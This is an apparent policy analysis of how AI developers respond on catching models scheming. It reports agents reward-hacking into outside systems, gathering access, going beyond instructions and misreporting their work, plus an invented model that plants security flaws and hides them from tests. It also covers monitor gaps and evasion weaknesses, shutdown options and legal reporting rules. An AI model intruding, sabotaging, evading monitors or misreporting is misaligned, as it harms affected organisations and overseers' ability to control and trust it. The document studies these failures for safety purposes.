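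On this evidence, the attack was mostly reward hacking, though deliberate and harmful. It doesn't fit the usual meaning of scheming. The long-running model's behavior fits even less well, because the model told its user what it was doing. Some agents came closer to scheming. OpenAI reports that they stopped working on their own tasks and began collecting access and information that might be useful to the group. A model that does this could become dangerous even without a long-term plan.

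This conclusion is uncertain because the investigators judged motive largely from the chain of thought, and Anthropic later decided that it had relied too much on the same kind of evidence. The agents discussed cheating explicitly, which makes it less likely that they were hiding some further aim, but a search of transcripts can't rule one out. The distinction mattered little to Hugging Face, and OpenAI had to take many of the same steps it would have taken in response to scheming.

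The investigation had a narrow scope. Nearly all of its data came from one week in July, so it didn't cover the message boards that agents had used in training since May or the later intrusion into OpenAI's own systems. The agreement also excluded from review the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the quality of its internal investigation, and its plans to prevent another attack. METR and Redwood did not see OpenAI's technical report before it came out and did not check its claims.

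The independent evidence therefore supports OpenAI's account of what the agents were trying to do, but the claim that earlier training had rewarded similar behavior rests on OpenAI's own review. This case shows the need for the independent investigations into root causes that METR has called for. Investigators can learn what the agents were trying to do from transcripts of the attack, but they would need the training records to establish how the agents came to behave that way.

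### Anthropic's measures and the September pause

Anthropic had similar problems in 2026, when its models broke into outside organizations' systems during cybersecurity evaluations. In an August 31 post, it reported that it had halted external cybersecurity evaluations and paused its riskier reinforcement-learning environments for several weeks. It later classified the intrusions as misalignment rather than operational failures. This matters for the response because fixing a badly configured test would not correct a model's tendency to attack whatever systems it can reach.

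OpenAI paused again in September, stopping training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. According to *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026), the company announced the pause hours after disclosing that agents searching government websites over the summer had gone beyond their instructions. OpenAI also linked the pause to the agent that reached a chatbot on September 20. It said it would resume training only when it was confident that it had additional safeguards.

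The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that OpenAI resumed reinforcement learning and internal use on October 1. During the pause, OpenAI had teams of its own agents try to escape from the research environment. The agents found previously unknown weaknesses, which OpenAI repaired. It also improved its monitoring and its ability to shut down runs. OpenAI concluded that agents had no easy way to reach the internet while hiding their activity from its monitors.

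This evidence shows more about whether OpenAI could contain its models than about whether they had become less inclined to escape. In November, OpenAI acknowledged that it could not yet fully rely on alignment to prevent harm, and said it considered training without live internet access the responsible approach. This is closer to Redwood Research's plan for working with a model that might be scheming than to claiming that retraining had solved the problem. Containment may be easier to maintain during research than after release, when a model needs access to real systems to be useful.

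In late September, OpenAI also dropped its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October. *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* (Moon, 2026) relayed a report that the model had not met the company's safety standards. According to Mint, it sometimes continued tasks without asking permission, used outside tools when that was unsafe, and gave users inaccurate accounts of what it had done. Astra was a different model from the one that had reached the chatbot.

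Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that GPT-6.1 Astra had improved in other ways, including being less likely to give up on difficult tasks. OpenAI had faced the same tradeoff with the research model behind the Hugging Face attack, whose persistence was useful only when a task had a legitimate solution. Developers who train a model not to give up may also need to teach it when to stop.

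OpenAI reportedly intended to train the model's base model further. A base model is the result of the first, largest stage of training, before the later training that shapes much of its behavior. If the fault came from that later training, going back to the base model would remove the fault without teaching any model to hide it, much like restarting from an earlier checkpoint. The fault could return if it began in the base model or if the new training uses the same faulty tasks. OpenAI's November post says it held back GPT-6.1 Astra because the model needed more time, so a later release is possible.

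### Checking the results from outside

Outside researchers have had more success checking OpenAI's monitoring than its retraining. From July 21 to August 11, METR and Redwood Research each placed one researcher inside OpenAI, with access to its internal code, documents and some technical staff. CNA's *AI safety group METR finds flaws in OpenAI’s internal monitoring system* reports that, by their estimate, the monitoring system could cover only about 75 to 94% of the internal activity of agents running on GPT-5.5 or stronger models. They also found several weaknesses that agents could in principle have used to evade monitoring. Their results describe the system as it was on or before July 21, and OpenAI was already expanding it while they worked.

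OpenAI said it had since fixed the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not verified this. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review* says that OpenAI received the full 61-page report, while the public got only a broad summary. OpenAI could remove sensitive information from that summary, and the evaluators had no right to disclose what it removed. The evaluators agreed to these terms for a pilot and said they expected greater transparency in future.

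Retraining is harder to check, because OpenAI published no rates of misbehavior before and after it retrained the long-running model. The research model behind the Hugging Face attack offers no comparison either, because OpenAI shut it down and applied the lessons to other models. The search for past incidents continued, and The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that by late October OpenAI had told more than 100 organizations about unauthorized activity by its agents. A later fall in that number might equally reflect better training or tighter containment.

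Outsiders can test the models that OpenAI releases. The UK AI Security Institute found that in a simulation, GPT-6 Astra, released after the attack, was more likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to carry out unauthorized supply-chain attacks, which tamper with software that other people will install. But in OpenAI's own simulation of internal coding tasks, Astra did better than Sol. Both results can be right, because the tests covered different situations and Astra is a more capable attacker. Neither result isolates the effect of the alignment training that OpenAI added after July.

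To measure that effect, outside researchers would need versions of the same model from before and after the new training, situations that OpenAI had not used in training, and enough information about the training to confirm that those situations were left out. OpenAI has the checkpoints and incident records to make such a test possible, but so far it has shared mainly transcripts and access to its monitoring system.

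## When shutting the model down is the better response

OpenAI shut down the research model behind the Hugging Face attack but kept selling GPT-5.6 Sol, although copies of Sol had taken part. "Shutdown" can mean several actions, which prevent different kinds of harm.

### What each kind of shutdown prevents

Pausing access is the mildest form of shutdown. The laboratory in the invented case could stop every copy of its model while engineers investigate the three flaws it appears to have planted. This prevents further harm during the investigation and causes fairly little disruption if the flaws turn out to be honest mistakes. But a pause doesn't remove the cause of the behavior, and the same model may return to use afterward.

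Withdrawing the model keeps it out of ordinary use indefinitely, though a few researchers may go on studying it. This prevents new attempts by that model but doesn't undo the old ones. Undiscovered flaws remain in the laboratory's code, and the model may have helped prepare the training data for its successor or the safety tests used to judge it. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks, identifies models used heavily inside AI companies as the main near-term concern for this kind of sabotage. Engineers therefore still have to review the withdrawn model's past work.

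Withdrawal also requires the developer to control every copy. *Coordinated pausing* (Alaga and Schuett, 2023) points out that a company can't restrict access to a model after releasing its parameters for anyone to download.

A successor trained the same way may have the same fault. Redwood Research imagines a company that catches its models trying to escape, tries to fix the cause without any principled method, and deploys a newly trained model. Redwood guesses that a reasonable observer might still think the new model is about 60% likely to be scheming. The company would also know less about the new model than about the old one, whose methods it had begun to learn.

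Halting every model of similar or greater capability protects against a fault that several models share. Alaga and Schuett propose something close to this for a developer that discovers dangerous capabilities in a model. The developer would stop training and deploying that model and similar ones, restrict access to similar models already in use, and stop publishing research that might help others build such models. Other developers would then do the same with their similar models. Alaga and Schuett don't specify whether to judge similarity by design, size, training data or computing power.

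Redwood's rule for which models to shut down is based on capability. The rule would shut down some models that don't have the fault and keep running some weaker models that do. But if the aim is to prevent a catastrophe, it is reasonable to worry most about the models most able to cause one.

Returning to an earlier checkpoint lets the developer keep a usable model without building on faulty parameters. It works only if the fault began after that checkpoint. To check this, the engineers could give older checkpoints the same access-control task, but a checkpoint that doesn't plant a flaw might be too weak to notice the opportunity.

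A developer could combine these measures. It might pause the model as soon as an engineer reports the flaws, halt similar models while it investigates, and then decide whether to withdraw the model or restart from an earlier checkpoint.

### Committing to a shutdown in advance

Under a catch-then-shut-down plan, a developer decides before deployment that it will stop using a model if it catches the model trying to escape. Redwood Research thinks AI companies should commit to this in advance because even an obvious decision can be hard to carry out in an emergency, though it concedes that the request may sound absurdly weak.

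The company may need to act quickly. OpenAI needed several days in July to find and stop every version of its research model. A company could do this much faster if it prepared by keeping a current list of where its models are running and giving staff clear authority to stop them.

Contracts are another obstacle to shutting a model down, because business customers often want agreements that penalize the supplier whenever its service is unavailable. Redwood suggests adding a clause that lets the developer disable the model, temporarily or permanently, if it finds evidence of an escape attempt. Otherwise, the developer could owe customers money for a responsible shutdown.

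Redwood also expects many people with a stake in the model to strongly oppose a shutdown. Their products or deadlines may depend on the model, and the early evidence may be open to dispute. To reduce this pressure, Alaga and Schuett suggest that a developer plan which other projects would use the idle computing power and avoid promising customers a release date.

*On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* argues more broadly for "building the brakes", meaning that society should already be able to hold back AI development by the time it has strong evidence that it needs to. A company that works out how to shut a model down only after catching it in scheming or sabotage may not be able to do so in time.

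A commitment to shut the model down could also give staff a reason to label scheming as reward hacking or a badly configured test, because calling it scheming would mean losing a product. The commitment should therefore state what evidence will trigger a shutdown, and the person who judges that evidence shouldn't be responsible for the product's revenue.

### Why deploy a model that might have to be shut down?

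Redwood describes several situations in which it could be reasonable to deploy a model while planning for a possible shutdown. It accepts that in other cases, a developer worried enough to make such a plan may be wrong to deploy the model at all.

A developer may think scheming is unlikely. Suppose, for illustration, that it first estimates a 25% chance that its model is scheming, and testing lowers this to 10%. It might then invest in catching an attempt without also preparing an expensive system for working with a known schemer. If it planned to shut the model down after the first catch, and a scheming model had a 5% chance of escaping before then, the overall risk of escape would be 10% of 5%, or 0.5%. If it instead kept using the model after a catch, and this raised a schemer's total chance of escape to 10%, the overall risk would double to 1%.

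People inside the company may also disagree about how likely scheming is and accept the plan as a compromise. Clear evidence from a caught model might help governments agree on stronger rules, and researchers could study the model's behavior in detail. These last two benefits don't justify deployment by themselves, because the developer could get them by catching the model in a sealed test.

Redwood replies that tests may not be enough. A model handles far more inputs in deployment than in testing, so behavior that appears only in rare circumstances might never show up in tests. The model may also be able to distinguish tests from real work. These are good reasons to keep watching for attempts after deployment, but they also mean that clean test results provide limited reassurance beforehand.

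The plan could also form part of a licensing system. Redwood imagines a regulator that requires developers to show that the total catastrophic risk from each deployment is below some limit, such as 2%. As part of its case, a developer could promise to stop the deployment if it found strong evidence of scheming. It could then apply again with a new safety plan, but it would have to assume that the model was scheming. The model would stay out of use while the regulator considered the application.

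### Redwood's minimum conditions

In a 2025 post, Redwood describes what it thinks a reasonable company should do, at minimum, when it first finds evidence that a production model is scheming. These minimum conditions apply to serious acts during normal use, such as a real attempt to escape or to sabotage research.

- The company should disclose the finding publicly.
- It should halt virtually all use of every model that is about as capable as the caught one or more so.
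- It should return any of these models to use, even internally, only if independent experts in AI safety believe this is the company's best way to reduce risk.
- Before doing so, it should publish the decision, the reasons for it, and the names of the experts.

Redwood would prefer a group appointed by a government, if a suitable one exists. The conditions still apply if the company thinks it has found the cause and fixed it in a new model. Otherwise, a company could avoid outside review by retraining the model and renaming it.

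The company could return a model to use only if the experts concluded that using it reduces risk more than the company's other options do, including leaving it switched off. Finding that the remaining risk is small, or that the model's commercial value outweighs it, wouldn't be enough.

It may be hard to find experts who are both knowledgeable and independent. A strict conflict-of-interest rule could look like Anthropic's, which bars outside reviewers and their superiors from having a financial stake in the company or family, romantic or household ties to anyone who works there. These reviewers comment on the company's risk reports but don't decide whether it may use a model. Anthropic's policy normally requires such a review only when a report covers an extremely capable model and the public version omits important information, though the company's oversight trust can request one at other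 times.

Redwood guesses that companies that deploy known schemers won't actually behave this responsibly.

### When withdrawing a model could increase risk

The main argument against shutdown is that the model may be reducing dangers from elsewhere. In his interview with 80,000 Hours, Shlegeris asked what a developer should do if it can't get its estimate of the chance of scheming below 5%. He thought it could obviously be very dangerous for one company to give up its models when more careless competitors might be pressing ahead or other AI systems might already have escaped.

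Anthropic similarly argued that if one company pauses development to build better safeguards while others continue without them, the least careful companies set the pace and the careful one loses its ability to do safety research. It acknowledged that this situation had not yet arisen, but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

This argument requires a comparison of risks. Let *O*₀ be the chance of a catastrophe from other developers' systems if the company withdraws its model, and *O*₁ the chance if it keeps using the model. Let *M* be the chance that the company's own model causes a catastrophe. If these chances are small enough to add together, continued use reduces the total risk only when

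*O*₀ − *O*₁ > *M*.

Even then, a safer model might do the same work. The company should keep the scheming model only if *O*₁ + *M* is also lower than the total risk with the best available substitute.

The numbers in this table are purely illustrative.

| Choice | Risk from other developers | Risk from the company's model | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Withdraw the model and use nothing in its place | 10% | 0% | 10% |
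| Keep the model, and its safety work is as useful as hoped | 7% | 2% | 9% |
| Keep the model, and it sabotages half of that benefit | 8.5% | 2% | 10.5% |
| Use a weaker model that the company trusts | 8.5% | 0.2% | 8.7% |

The scheming model reduces the total risk from 10% to 9% if its work is as useful as hoped. But the weaker model reduces it to 8.7%, even though its work achieves only half as much. With no substitute, the company could justify keeping the scheming model as long as it added less than 3 percentage points of risk. Having the weaker model available lowers that limit to 1.7 points.

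The third row may be the most important, because a scheming model could sabotage the work that was supposed to justify keeping it. GPT-6 Astra did worse on tasks framed as safety research, though OpenAI didn't establish that it was scheming. A company that saw such a gap would need to check the quality of the model's safety work, as well as whether the model tried to escape.

The comparison also supports keeping the model in use only for work that reduces outside risk. Finding vulnerabilities in widely used software might qualify, as might safety research that people can check, but writing marketing copy would not. A company could argue that ordinary sales pay for its safety research, but it would then need to show that it couldn't fund the research another way.

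### Who makes the estimate

A company that earns money from its model has an incentive to overestimate *O*₀ − *O*₁ and underestimate *M*. It also usually can't see enough of its competitors' safeguards to know how dangerous their systems are. Competitors have a stake in the decision too, since they may gain customers if the company shuts its model down.

Every developer can also make the same argument. If two companies each keep a dangerous model in service because the other does, both add to the total risk. Alaga and Schuett's plan for a coordinated pause is meant to avoid this by making it easier for one company to stop when another does. The pause could be voluntary or depend on an agreement between companies, a shared auditor or a law. They warn that an agreement might violate antitrust law, which restricts cooperation between competitors.

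Anthropic's policy contains a partial safeguard against self-interested estimates. The chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy usually approve its risk reports. But if a decision to proceed depends heavily on comparing Anthropic's risks with those from other developers, both the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which oversees the company, must also approve the report. Anthropic must then explain what it knows about competitors' capabilities and safeguards, what benefits it expects, and what it has done to encourage regulation. These requirements make the reasoning easier to challenge, but they fall short of Redwood's recommendation to give the decision to an independent group.

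If the suspected model helps estimate its own usefulness, the company has another reason to doubt the estimate. Anthropic's policy warns that highly capable systems might do much of the analysis behind a risk assessment and might be able to manipulate the evidence. The laboratory in the invented case shouldn't let copies of the caught model estimate how useful that model is.

This comparison leaves out the possibility, which Redwood mentions, that AI systems have interests that matter morally. If they do, it is more troubling to keep using a model that is known to be scheming, especially if the model never agreed to the work.

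### Facts that favor shutdown

An attempt that nearly succeeded is a strong reason to shut the model down, as Redwood acknowledges. A developer should worry much more about an attempt that only one weak safeguard blocked than about one that several safeguards blocked independently.

The invented case looks bad by this standard. The monitor missed all three planted flaws, and an engineer found the first one during a review. If the monitor caught 60% of such flaws and its misses were independent, it would miss all three only about 6% of the time. The laboratory should therefore assume that the monitor catches far fewer than 60%, at least of flaws of this type, until new tests show otherwise.

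The case for shutdown is also stronger when engineers don't know what caused the scheming or sabotage. If they can trace it to a faulty training task, they can fix the task and look for other models trained on it. Without an explanation, they can't predict when the model will try again or tell whether its successor will have the same fault. They could still put tighter limits on the model, but they would have little basis for deciding which uses were safe.

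Redwood's techniques stop working when people can't interpret what the model did, for example when research sabotage is too subtle for anyone to confirm. Anyone who keeps using the model is then relying on work that nobody can properly check.

Some planted behaviors in the experiments came back after training seemed to have removed them. If a retrained model passes the developer's tests and then commits sabotage again, the developer knows that those tests can miss the fault, so another good result on them should count for little. The developer should then hesitate to retrain the same model again.

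Monitors that share the policy's fault may provide little protection. Shlegeris compares this with the risk of spies at Google, where he thinks probably fewer than 1% of employees are spies. A second employee who reviews a sensitive action is therefore unlikely to be one too. If exactly 1% were spies and Google chose two employees independently, both would be spies in only 1 of 10,000 cases. But when one copy of a model is scheming, the other copies probably are too. A well-trained second copy might still report the first, but the developer can't assume that it is independent.

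A weaker trusted model avoids some of this problem, though it may miss sophisticated sabotage. If the developer has neither a reliable trusted monitor nor enough people to review the work, the case for shutdown is much stronger.

### What companies have committed to do

Alaga and Schuett cite a survey of 51 experts in which 93% agreed that leading laboratories should pause development if they detected sufficiently dangerous capabilities. But the survey didn't ask specifically about scheming, and supporting a pause in principle is easier than withdrawing a valuable product.

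Shlegeris told 80,000 Hours that he thought it extremely implausible that developers would pause for long in response to a serious risk of misalignment. He had also become much more pessimistic about how many safety measures companies would have the time or willingness to adopt. OpenAI paused training twice later in 2026, once for about two weeks and once for 11 days, which shows that a leading company will stop some work but not that it will stop for long.

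Anthropic weakened its commitment to pausing in February 2026. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, the company had promised to stop training a model that crossed a certain threshold unless it could be certain the model would be safe. One executive told TIME that it didn't make sense to make such commitments alone while competitors were "blazing ahead".

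Version 3.4 of the policy, which took effect in July, commits Anthropic to delaying development and deployment as needed in two situations. Both involve models that could replace all of Anthropic's research staff at competitive cost, or that are associated with a dramatic acceleration in AI progress.

- If Anthropic has or will soon have such a model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. It can stop delaying if it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
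- If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to having one, can make a strong safety argument, it will delay until its own precautions are at least as good.

Catching a model attempting sabotage doesn't trigger either commitment, but it might lead to a public report. Anthropic promises to publish an analysis within 30 days of determining that an internal model could pose misalignment risks well above those it has already analyzed publicly.

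Anthropic (2026) clarified in April that it remained free to pause whenever it thought this appropriate, and its policy states that it would strongly consider doing so in other situations. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* also notes that Anthropic did not lower any of its existing protections. But one commenter in the discussion *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* objected that the company had turned an unconditional commitment into a conditional one. This is a problem for any plan to shut a model down after catching it scheming or sabotaging. Such a plan is useful mainly because it limits what a company can decide under pressure, and a company that can rewrite its own policy can remove that limit.

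OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* focuses on what a model can do. It requires strong safeguards during development for any model that reaches the Critical level in a dangerous capability, even if the company doesn't plan to release it. An internal safety group makes recommendations, which OpenAI's leaders can approve or reject, and a board committee oversees these decisions.

OpenAI followed this approach with Astra. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that the company paused internal work that didn't meet stricter security requirements after it could no longer rule out that the model had Critical cybersecurity capabilities. The framework can therefore lead to a real pause, but OpenAI acted because of Astra's capabilities rather than evidence of scheming.

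Under a newer OpenAI rule, staff should pause an activity if they can't quickly dismiss a severe alert. This rule depends more directly on behavior, because a likely violation of a critical security boundary triggers it. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) estimates that the monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the work it checks.

This rule lets staff act quickly because they don't have to prove first that a model is scheming. But it applies to a specific activity, such as a training run, and doesn't require OpenAI to withdraw the model or halt similar ones. It also doesn't specify what evidence would be enough to resume the activity. OpenAI said in August that it would revise its broader framework to bring monitoring, alignment and security together.

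### What the law requires after a catch

California's SB 53 requires developers of the most advanced models to report critical safety incidents to the state. These include cases where a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring. According to the California Assembly analysis, deception in a test designed to provoke it doesn't count. Goodwin's *California moves to regulate frontier AI with a focus on catastrophic risk* (2025) adds that the deception must also show a materially increased risk of catastrophe.

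The three planted flaws might qualify, because the model apparently left out tests to hide weaknesses in a security system. But the laboratory would first have to judge whether the flaws meaningfully increased catastrophic risk. Variants that the engineers later staged to provoke the same behavior would probably not meet the definition.

Brookings' *What is California’s AI safety law* explains that developers have 15 days to report an incident, or 24 hours if there is an imminent threat to the public. Violations can cost up to $1 million each. The report must include the date, a short description, the reasons the incident qualifies, and whether it involved internal use of the model. A developer could meet all these requirements and keep the model running.

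California's SB-53 could give a voluntary shutdown promise some legal weight. AI Safety Newsletter's *California’s SB-53 Passes the Legislature* notes that developers must publish a safety framework and must not lie about whether they are complying with it. A company that included a shutdown promise in its framework therefore couldn't legally lie about having kept it. But the company could change the framework, as long as it published the change within 30 days.

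New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027, and has a shorter deadline than California's law. According to Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025), developers have 72 hours to report an incident, even if they only reasonably believe it occurred. California requires a report only when an incident has definitely taken place. This difference could matter a great deal after suspected sabotage, because proving that a model acted deliberately may take weeks.

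Fisher Phillips' *New York governor signs sweeping AI safety law* reports that a new state office will register developers, issue regulations and publish annual reports on AI safety risks, and that the state attorney general will enforce the law. These powers could lead to closer supervision, but the reporting duty doesn't by itself require a developer to shut down a model.

The European Union's rules come closer to requiring a shutdown. Its code of practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, but companies can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Companies that sign the code agree to report serious incidents and to proceed with a model only if they judge its risks acceptable. If they judge the risks unacceptable, the possible responses listed in the code include restricting or withdrawing the model. The company makes this judgment first, so catching a model scheming or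 sabotaging work doesn't automatically lead to a shutdown.

The AI Act also allows the European Commission to request that a company restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model, and to fine a company that doesn't comply. By intervening this way, the Commission could force a company to stop using a model. But this power mainly covers models offered on the European market, and may not cover a model that a laboratory uses only for its own research.
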